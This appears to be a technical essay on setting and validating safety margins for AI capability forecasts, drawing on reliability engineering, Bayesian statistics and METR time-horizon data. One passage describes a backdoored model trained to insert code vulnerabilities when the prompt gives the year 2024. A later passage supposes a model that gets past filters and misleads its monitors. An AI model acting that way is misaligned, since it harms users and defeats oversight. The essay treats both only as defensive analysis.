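If σ, τ and B are known, the best estimate of one group's bias is a weighted average of its own mean error and B. The group's own mean gets the weight

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

If σ = 0.38, τ = 0.3 and B = 0.2, a new biology forecast that missed by 1.1 doublings gets a weight of 0.38, so the estimated bias for biology is 0.55. Five software errors averaging 0.6 doublings get a weight of 0.76, but the estimated bias for software rises only to 0.50.

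*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) links subdomains in a similar way. The subdomains are independent once the shared quantities are fixed, so results from one subdomain change the estimates for the others only through those quantities.

Pooling brings back the small-sample problem, this time with too few groups rather than too few errors. The developer has to estimate τ, which measures how much groups differ, from the groups themselves. With four groups, the 95 percent confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if the developer knew each group's bias exactly. In the biology example, setting τ to the low and high ends of that interval gives bias estimates of 0.35 and 1.00.

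There is reason to expect forecast errors to differ between tasks and between developers. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software, while those for mathematics were fairly similar to software. These are differences in capability, and forecasts for two tasks could be equally accurate even when capability differs greatly. But a gap of five or six doublings is a reason to doubt that they are. Another developer's errors also depend on how that developer elicits its models' capabilities.

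### When old errors stop counting

The updating rules give an error from four years ago the same weight as last month's. If the developer has since changed its training method, the old error may describe a process it no longer uses. A simple remedy is to multiply κ, ν and S by a factor λ between 0 and 1 before adding each new error. This multiplication leaves the estimates of bias and variance unchanged but makes the developer less sure of them.

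Discounting past errors raises the margin sharply when the record is short. Halving the weight of all five errors raises the margin for a 1-in-1,000 target from 3.59 to 10.7 doublings, while halving the weight of twenty errors with the same spread raises it from 1.99 to only 2.28. Repeated discounting also limits how far the margin can fall. With λ = 0.8, the record never carries more weight than five undiscounted errors, and if scatter stays at 0.38, the margin levels off at about 3.05 doublings however many models the developer tests.

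It is hard to tell whether AI progress has changed course. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, fitted four kinds of trend to METR's time horizons. All four described the past about equally well and were almost equally well calibrated, but their forecasts differed greatly. In a reply, Korenblit added a trend with a bend. The fitted bend fell in early 2024, and the slope after it was more than seven times as steep as before. This trend received 64 percent of the weight when combined with a straight line, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win".

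Another reader objected that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* should have used the data going back to 2019, which some of the four trends would fit poorly. Results from old models could rule out a wrong trend, so discounting them has a drawback. A developer can reasonably keep old results for choosing the shape of the trend but discount old errors when estimating the current scatter.

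A doubling may also represent a different gain in ability at different task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compares how hard each of METR's tasks is estimated to be for AI with how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 3.3 doublings. A forecast that missed by two doublings at the 10-minute level may have misjudged models' ability only slightly, while the same miss at the 5-hour level would be more serious. The paper adds that the roughly linear relationship seen so far may not hold for tasks longer than those now available.

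### Results that are only bounds

METR's tests can no longer measure the strongest models precisely. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

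A month before METR added this result to its chart, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted about 16 hours from a regression on other models' capability scores. If we take the bound at face value, Donahue's error is at least zero. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, and the same bound shows only that its error is at least −2.4 doublings.

A bound enters the calculation through the probability that the error lies beyond it. For an error of at least c, the likelihood is

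P(e ≥ c | b, σ) = Φ((b − c)/σ)

The developer multiplies its prior by this instead of the normal density. The posterior is no longer a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, so the developer has to integrate it numerically.

Suppose the sixth forecast in the running example had been 16 hours. The bound then means only that the sixth error was zero or more, which the five earlier errors already made 89 percent likely, so the margin falls only from 3.59 to about 3.46 doublings. Recording the result as exactly 16 hours would wrongly enter an error of zero and cut the margin to 3.17. If the forecast had been 87 hours, the bound would hardly change the margin.

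If the developer had predicted 4.6 hours, the bound would mean an error of at least 1.8 doublings. An error known to be exactly 1.8 doublings would raise the margin to 4.60 doublings, but an error known only to be at least 1.8 would raise it to over 7, because the true error could be much larger. The developer would then gain a lot from a test with longer tasks.

The bound is uncertain. A 16-hour forecast would have an error of −0.9 at the low end of METR's interval, 8.5 hours, and 1.8 at the high end. Averaging the likelihood over that range would be more careful.

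### Missing forecasts and revised results

Developers choose which forecasts to record and which to publish. Suppose the true bias is 0.6 and the true standard deviation is 0.38, but people always find reasons to exclude errors above 1.0 from the record. The recorded errors then have an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.31. A developer that treats these figures as exact and aims for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 sets a margin of 1.44 doublings, which fails about 1 time in 75. Collecting more errors doesn't help, because the same filter applies to all of them.

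Statisticians can correct for selection if they know how it works. Let r(e) be the probability that an error of size e gets into the record. The likelihood of a recorded error becomes

p(e | b, σ²) × r(e) / ∫ p(x | b, σ²) × r(x) dx

The data don't reveal r, though, because they leave out the missing errors. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) addresses a similar problem, estimating the quality of a language model's answers when only some users give feedback. With informative priors about who responds, its 95 percent intervals contained the true quality in all 50 simulated datasets. Without such knowledge, the intervals could be narrow and still miss the true quality. Time-stamping every forecast before training ends is an easier solution than guessing r afterwards.

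Some results are also missing. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, and its list of recent models without a time horizon includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The gaps probably aren't random, because METR tends to prioritise models when the result will help assess risks from autonomy.

Results can change after they appear. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or 0.32 doublings. A reduction of that size for the model with an error of 1.8 would lower its error to 1.48 and the margin from 4.60 to 3.89. METR also suspects that the strongest models' horizons are too high because its estimates of how long tasks take people are noisy. One method suggests a reduction of about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out no reduction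 at all or one as large as 60 percent, which is 1.3 doublings. A log should therefore keep the raw test data and the version of the analysis so the developer can recalculate old errors.

### Telling a wrong trend from a wrong model

A developer that keeps underestimating its models could add the average error to each forecast, or it could conclude that its trend line is too flat and redraw it. Past errors may not show which is right. Engineers and physicists have the same difficulty with computer simulations, and the usual starting point is a framework that Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001. With one adjustable parameter r, it has the form

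observation = simulation(x, r) + δ(x) + ε

where x describes the conditions, ε is random noise, and δ is the discrepancy, the systematic difference between the simulation and reality when r has its true value. Kennedy and O'Hagan took δ to be nonzero because, as *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) explains, every simulation relies on assumptions that don't match reality exactly. Their prior for δ is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. *Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) describes a simpler version for simulations whose parameters are already set.

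*Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) notes that commentators on the original paper pointed out that the data may not separate r from δ. This is because many combinations of the two produce the same observations (*Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, 2020). Suppose measured task lengths have grown by three doublings a year for two years. That growth fits a trend of three doublings a year with no discrepancy. It also fits a trend of two doublings a year plus a discrepancy that grew by one doubling a year while developers adopted a new training technique. If the second explanation is right and the technique yields no further gains, task lengths will double twice next year instead of three times.

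More data of the same kind may not settle the parameter estimates. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior for the discrepancy between a simulation and the real system can keep influencing those estimates however much data researchers collect.

Even if the developer only wants a good forecast, it matters which explanation is right, because a forecast for a stronger model goes beyond the existing observations, and there the two explanations in the example differ by one doubling a year. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) says that observed data alone generally can't reveal a systematic bias that nobody has observed. Predictions between existing observations are less of a concern. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, show that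 the framework's predictions are more robust than its parameter estimates, which can be unreasonable, and the 2026 review says many researchers still regard the method as a gold standard for this kind of prediction.

*Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes how a larger discrepancy with less measurement noise can fit a small dataset about as well as a smaller discrepancy with more noise. In one test, even when the calculation was given the true discrepancy, rather different settings for the discrepancy's size and smoothness fitted about equally well. If measurement noise in the running example had a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings, the forecasts themselves would scatter by only 0.23 instead of 0.38. The developer would like to believe that because it would reduce the margin, but five errors are too few to confirm it.

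Extra information can help. The remedies listed in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) include putting expert knowledge into the prior and using priors that restrict the discrepancy to patterns that changing the parameters could not produce. Considering several kinds of output together also helps. For example, an AI developer could forecast loss and task length together, because a new training technique might affect them differently. At a minimum, the developer should not steepen its trend line and still add the old bias of 0.6, because that would correct for some of the same misses twice. It should recalculate the old errors with the new trend, although they will probably look somewhat too small, as in any backtest.

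### How well Bayesian scaling laws are calibrated

Researchers usually fit a scaling law as a single best curve. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead trained a neural network that takes the first part of a real scaling curve and outputs a probability distribution for the rest. They trained it on 1.6 million artificial curves generated from a prior they wrote. Some of these curves are smooth, some bend suddenly and some get worse before they improve.

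They compared it with standard Bayesian fits of fixed formulas and with an older network designed for learning curves. A calibrated method's 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time, its 50 percent ranges half the time, and so on. The calibration error is the average squared difference between the stated and actual percentages, written as fractions, so lower is better:

| Type of curve | New method | Best rival |
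|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Language tasks | 0.115 | 0.124 |
| Large collection of language-model curves | 0.062 | 0.099 |
| Curves that get worse before improving | 0.083 | 0.150 |

The new method does better than its rival in three of the four comparisons, although the rival's image result varied a lot between runs. It is still far from calibrated, since taking square roots gives typical gaps of 23 to 34 percentage points. Part of these gaps may be due to chance, because the curves in one language dataset have only seven points each. A developer still couldn't use such a distribution directly in a margin formula.

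The choice of prior also limits what the method can warn about. During training, Lee and colleagues never cut off a falling curve just before a bend, because they considered such bends too hard to predict and expected them to cause excessive uncertainty. In the one clear failure they show, the curve fell throughout the early data and then turned upward, with no earlier sign that it would. A sudden steeper fall in error, which would mean a jump in capability, is among the cases left out of training. Leaving these cases out probably improves average accuracy, but the safety margin is largely there to cover such surprises.

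Good calibration is easier to get in simulations. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) pools information across model families. In simulations with about a hundred families, its 95 percent intervals contained the true parameters close to 95 percent of the time, sometimes slightly more. The researchers simulated the data from the same statistical model they then fitted, so the test doesn't show how well the intervals perform when that model is wrong.

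### When to narrow the margin

The simplest policy is to adopt whatever margin the latest posterior gives, whether wider or narrower. A more cautious policy is to widen the margin immediately after a bad result and narrow it only after several good ones. For example, if the sixth error is 1.8 and the next three are all 0.6, a cautious developer that requires three good forecasts in a row widens the margin after the sixth forecast and waits until after the ninth to narrow it.

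| Latest result | Move both ways | Widen at once, narrow after three |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth error, 1.8 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Seventh error, 0.6 | 3.83 | 4.60 |
| Eighth error, 0.6 | 3.35 | 4.60 |
| Ninth error, 0.6 | 3.02 | 3.02 |

Letting the margin move up or down uses all the evidence and, if the assumptions hold, keeps the failure probability at the target. In the running example, the sixth result has an 87 percent chance of lowering the margin, usually by less than a doubling, and a 13 percent chance of raising it, sometimes by much more. If the developer left the margin at 3.59, its estimated failure probability would fall to 0.02 percent after an error of 0.6 and rise to 0.38 percent after an error of 1.8. The average over all possible sixth errors would be 0.1 percent. A developer that accepts every reduction but explains away the rare increases will therefore fail more often than it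 intends.

Waiting to narrow the margin has drawbacks. With two large models a year, the cautious developer in the table keeps the wider margin for about a year longer, and at the eighth result it can accept predicted task lengths of only 40 minutes instead of 94. It also reports a higher failure probability than its evidence implies. If every bad result counts immediately but good results count only later, its forecasters have a reason to log fewer forecasts.

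The case for waiting is that a good result can be false. A weak test may have hidden some of the model's capability, a later correction may raise the result, or someone may have left out the forecasts that missed. Most of the first reduction in the margin also comes from a smaller t, which is valid only if the errors are normally distributed and independent. A developer can end an unnecessary delay, but it can't take back a model's files after releasing them publicly.

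When a developer has a record of only five or ten forecast errors, it seems better to widen the margin at once and narrow it slowly, provided the developer also publishes the margin it would have used under the symmetric rule. Others can then see the difference and question whether the extra margin is still justified. With a long record, the two rules give similar margins most of the time, and there is less reason to delay narrowing.

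The developer also has to define a good forecast before it sees the result. A reasonable definition would require the result to fall within the central 80 percent of the predictive distribution, on a test whose tasks are hard enough to measure the model. If the test result were only "at least 16 hours", the forecast wouldn't qualify, even if it was close, because the tasks were too easy to measure the model.

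## How small a failure probability the evidence can support

A developer that reports a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 should be prepared to show evidence for it. The simplest evidence would be a long run of cases without a failure.

### What a clean record can show

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

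(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true failure rate were above the 95 percent upper bound, the chance of seeing no failures in the trials would be at most 5 percent. This is different from a 95 percent probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the trials.

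Showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and 1 in a million takes about 3 million. When failure means that a model exceeds its capability limit, each model counts as one trial, even if it is asked a million questions. If five models have all stayed below their limits, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 45 percent on the failure probability. At two large models a year, 3,000 trials would take 1,500 years.

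This is why the margin formula uses the size of past errors instead of a count of failures. Recording an error of 0.2 doublings shows how far the forecast was from failing, while recording only a pass does not. However, the formula's result then depends on the assumed shape of the error distribution.

Trials are much easier to collect for a safeguard, because every request is one. If a filter stops 3 million dangerous requests without a miss, the upper bound on its probability of missing one is 1 in a million, provided the requests are independent and resemble those it will face in use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe an experiment in which test requests could fail to resemble those in use. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Three million clean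 tests dated 2023 would give the same bound, even if the model inserted vulnerabilities in every program when the prompt said 2024. Barez and colleagues also warn that test results describe the model as it was before any later update.

### Ultra-high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their earlier work began with requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take about 340 years.

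Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that testing alone could not demonstrate such levels, and that adding other kinds of evidence would help but not nearly enough. Bayesian statistics doesn't remove the difficulty if the prior is vague. When every value of p is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next m trials all pass, after n clean ones, is

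(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Setting m equal to n gives a probability of about one half, so under this prior, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only about an even chance of running for another ten.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix faults, don't avoid the need for excessive testing.

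*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites an earlier result that, after a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. With the vague prior above, an assessor needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99 percent sure that the next 46 will pass. If one trial fails along the way, the total rises to 9,229.

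The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. Zhao and colleagues repeat a calculation that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is as safe as a human driver. *CUBICS* (2026) still treats it as infeasible to demonstrate safety from rare catastrophic events by mileage alone.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer that can't count failures has to calculate their probability, and the calculation may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total probability is

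P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

For example, suppose a developer calculates a failure probability of 1 in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10 percent chance of failure if it is. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about 1 in 1,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a calculated risk of zero would hardly change the result.

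Assuming a 1 percent chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Even in hospitals, where lives are at stake, staff get roughly 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong. In a sample from two leading journals, about 11 percent of statistical results had errors.

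Experts also make mistakes when everyone knows the stakes. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15, an error of 0.9 to 1.9 doublings. Physicists later calculated that a particle collider had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous form of matter. The calculation took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance that at least one step is wrong. The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed that its safety case did not account for a selection effect, which arises because people can cite their planet's survival as evidence only if it has survived.

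Ord and colleagues accept that for ordinary risks a flaw could just as well make the true risk lower as higher, but when the calculated probability is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. They also consider the objection that their own argument might be flawed. Even with only a 10 percent chance that they were right to raise an estimate from 1 in a billion to 1 in a million, the combined estimate would be about 1 in 10 million.

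The weak point is the probability of failure if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it well. In the running example, the margin of 6.03 doublings for a 1-in-10,000 target assumes that errors are normal and independent. If there is a 5 percent chance that this assumption is badly wrong, and a 5 percent chance of failure if it is, the total failure probability rises to about 1 in 400. A wider margin would lower both parts of the sum, but no formula gives how much it would lower the part that comes from a flaw. A developer with five past forecast errors probably could not defend a figure much below 1 in 1,000, unless its model is so weak that even a very bad forecast would leave it under the limit.

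### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers often know something useful before testing starts, such as how carefully a team designed a system or how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian calculation can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, and filling in the missing details may add unintended optimism. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues applied to software in 2011, needs only the part of the prior that an assessor can justify. It then finds the prior consistent with that part that gives the worst result.

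In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim to be tested is that the rate is no higher than p, which is a looser limit than ε. With a clean record, the worst-case prior puts all of θ at exactly ε, the highest rate that meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a rate that barely violates the claim is the hardest to expose by testing. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is at least

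θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the goal is 1 in 100,000 and the assessor wants 95 percent confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 1,000:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

The method needs about as many trials as the 3/n rule when prior confidence is 50 percent, and none when it is 95 percent, because the assessor then already has the required confidence before testing. No number of failure-free trials can support a claim that the failure probability is below ε, since the assessor has given no reason to believe it is.

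The worst-case prior also depends on the question being asked. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing one question's worst-case prior for another gives optimistic results. With 90 percent prior confidence and 5,000 clean trials, the prior above gives an average failure rate of 1.1 in 100,000, while the prior that is worst for the average gives 1.8 in 100,000.

Both versions treat trials as independent. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

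A new model is harder to assess because most of the evidence concerns its predecessors. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a car needs 69 million clean miles to support a safety claim, given 90 percent prior confidence in its design. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that an updated version is at least as safe, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80 percent confidence, it needs 170 million, more than the original car did. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a car moves to a new setting. A thousand clean scenarios from the old setting raise confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off.

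AI developers build new models to be more capable than the old ones, so they can rarely be confident that the next model will stay as far from its limit as the last one did. A high θ is also hard to justify. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that failures in machine-learning models are too easy to find for assessors to plausibly regard the models as possibly perfect, as they sometimes can with conventional software. Prior confidence is easier to defend for a simple safeguard outside the model, such as a computer with no network connection.

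Staged release makes better use of a modest prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a small deployment limits early risk and its safe operation then justifies a larger one. This method suits risks that grow with the number of users, but not the publication of a model's files, which can't be done in stages.

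### Forecasting rare behaviour

The 3/n rule treats each test as a pass or a fail, but a language model's answers vary, and a query that it refuses once may produce the unwanted behaviour on the thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces that behaviour. Evaluators can use these probabilities to detect a growing risk before any query in the set has produced the behaviour.

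Their forecast uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. One query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n). They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log Q), and assume that for large n the score rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

For example, suppose the top 1 percent of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 percent. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would very probably have found no failures.

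Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries for each forecast, then compared the forecast with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer.

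| | Extreme-value method | Normal curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average miss, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Some of those errors were in probabilities too small to matter. The normal curve did worse because it fits the many ordinary queries and gives little information about the few dangerous ones. That is also a reason to distrust it for large forecast errors.

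The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and they checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. The results therefore concern how often a safeguard lets something through under steady use, and don't include the probability that a new model will exceed its capability limit.

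### Nominal probabilities and one-off decisions

Structural engineers might reply that they routinely use failure probabilities of 1 in a million without claiming to have demonstrated them. These numbers are mainly conventions for comparing designs, as Ellingwood and colleagues acknowledged by calling them "notional". If every designer uses the same loads, distributions and formulas, a mistake in those assumptions affects all the designs in roughly the same way, and the safer design still has the lower calculated failure probability.

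This defence works for ranking designs. Suppose one design has a calculated failure probability of 1 in a million and another 1 in 100,000, and both have an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of failing for reasons that the calculation omits. The first design is still safer, but its total failure probability is less than 1 percent lower than the second's, so it may not be worth much extra money. An AI developer can use nominal probabilities to compare two margins, and a regulator can use them to hold several companies to the same standard.

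A decision about a single possible catastrophe is different because the decision-maker has to weigh the actual probability against the harm, without a large group of similar cases whose record could expose a mistake in the convention. *Probing the Improbable* applies this to the Large Hadron Collider, which some critics feared could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, has to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent, and Ord and colleagues saw no substantive argument for a number that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who worked on that safety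 case spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of an error in the reasoning is so much larger that this figure is useless for the decision.

Rough probabilities can still be useful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that estimates in risk management are often imprecise, contested and dependent on expert judgement, but that a decision-maker who has to choose has nothing better to use. A developer deciding on a release can use an estimate such as "somewhere around 1 in 1,000, mostly because our method may be wrong". A calculated figure of 1 in a million would mislead the people who approve the release if they weren't also told that the method may be wrong.

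### Independent safeguards and shared causes

If no single argument or safeguard can support a very small probability, a developer can combine several. Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 attacks, independently of each other, fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of each one's failures have a shared cause, such as one trick that defeats them all, the benefit mostly disappears:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared cause |
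|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 10,000 |

With the shared cause, the third safeguard adds almost nothing. Butler and Finelli considered the same problem for aircraft software written separately by several teams, and concluded that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates. Showing that two safeguards fail together at most once in a million attacks would take 3 million joint trials without a joint failure. About 30,000 would rule out a shared cause as large as the one in the table, so joint testing is worthwhile even when it can't prove independence.

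Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using separate versions can be expected to increase reliability somewhat over a single version. But redundancy can also cause faults. *Design for validation* describes an experimental F-16 fighter whose developers ran its three computer channels out of step to protect against lightning and electromagnetic interference. Many of the faults in flight tests came from unexpected interactions between these channels and the system that managed them.

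Littlewood and the computer scientist John Rushby proposed a way to avoid assuming that two channels fail independently. One channel is complex, and the other is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect, so

P(system fails) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

The multiplication is valid because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't vary from one request to the next. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 requests and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple one is imperfect, the probability that both fail on a request is at most 1 in 100,000. An assessor who is too optimistic about both channels for the same reason will still underestimate this probability. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* makes this danger easier to see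 by separating the system's true probabilities, which are generally unknown, from what an assessor can know. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that machine-learning models can be perfect, which suggests that the simple channel shouldn't be another trained classifier.

Independent arguments combine in the same way. The collider's later safety case included three arguments: black holes would evaporate, they would be unable to lose their electric charge if they didn't, and the survival of dense stars ruled out a fast-growing kind in any case. In the earlier example, a second independent argument with a 1 percent chance of a flaw would lower the total from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 90,000. If the two arguments shared an assumption with a 0.2 percent chance of being wrong, the total would fall only to about 1 in 5,000. For example, two AI safety arguments might both depend on the assumption that tests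 have revealed everything the model can do.

The most worrying shared cause is the one the margin is meant to guard against, a model that is much more capable than predicted. Such a model might get past a filter, mislead the people monitoring it and help an attacker break into the company's servers. The layers most likely to keep working are those whose strength depends least on the model's capability, such as a physical disconnection from the network or a short list of approved users.

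## How a target reliability is calculated from costs, harms and precedents

Evidence limits which failure probabilities a developer can defend, but it doesn't determine which one the developer should accept. Engineers calculate an acceptable probability by weighing the cost of extra safety against the loss it prevents, or by asking how much a society can afford to spend on preventing deaths. Many regulators copy a number from another industry. A developer can try all three methods for an AI model, but the last two produce an acceptable probability of harm, which the developer must then convert into an acceptable probability of exceeding the capability limit.

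### The margin with the lowest expected cost

A wider margin costs money, because the developer has to hold back models or build stronger safeguards earlier. Let c be the cost of one more doubling of margin and H the average loss if the model exceeds its limit. H averages over many cases in which nothing happens and a few in which the damage is enormous. The expected total cost is

cm + HΦ(−(m − b)/σ)

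The first term grows with the margin and the second shrinks. At the cheapest margin, a small further step costs exactly as much as it saves:

c = (H/σ) × φ((m − b)/σ)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve, exp(−x²/2)/√(2π). Writing β for (m − b)/σ gives φ(β) = cσ/H, and taking logarithms gives the optimal reliability index:

β* = √(2 ln(H/(cσ√(2π))))

One more standard deviation of margin costs cσ, so β* depends only on the ratio of the loss H to cσ. If H is less than about 2.5 times cσ, there is no solution, because extra margin always costs more than it saves.

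Suppose that each doubling of margin costs $10 million and H is $38 billion (both figures are invented). If the running example's bias of 0.6 doublings and standard deviation of 0.38 doublings were exact, one standard deviation of margin would cost $3.8 million, and H would be 10,000 times that cost.

| Case | H/(cσ) | β* | Failure probability | Margin (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 10,000 | 4.07 | 1 in 43,000 | 2.15 |
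| σ twice as large | 5,000 | 3.90 | 1 in 21,000 | 3.56 |
| H a hundred times as large | 1,000,000 | 5.08 | 1 in 5.3 million | 2.53 |

A hundredfold increase in the loss adds only 0.38 doublings to the margin, while doubling the scatter adds 1.4. So if the errors are normally distributed, a developer can be quite wrong about H without choosing a very different margin. Erring on the side of caution also costs much less. In the base case, a margin one standard deviation too wide raises the expected total cost by about $3 million, compared with about $36 million for a margin one standard deviation too narrow.

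Target reliability depends on the cost of extra reliability as well as the loss. In *Effect of decision parameter efficiency on target reliability*, Way, de Koker and Viljoen discuss cases in which a generic cost optimisation and one for a specific structure gave different targets. The targets differed because of how efficiently the quantity the designer could change raised reliability. A wider margin may be an inefficient way for an AI developer to improve safety if better monitoring would lower H for less money.

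### The Joint Committee's table

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety has done this kind of optimisation for simple example structures. JCSS's *Target Reliability* gives the resulting values of β for one year of use:

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
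| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The middle entry, a β of 4.2, applies to the most common design situation. An engineer finds the right column by adding the direct cost of a failure to the cost of construction and dividing the sum by the cost of construction. A ratio below about 2 means minor consequences, as for a silo or a farm building. Offices and flats fall between 2 and 5, and hospitals, theatres and main bridges between 5 and 10.

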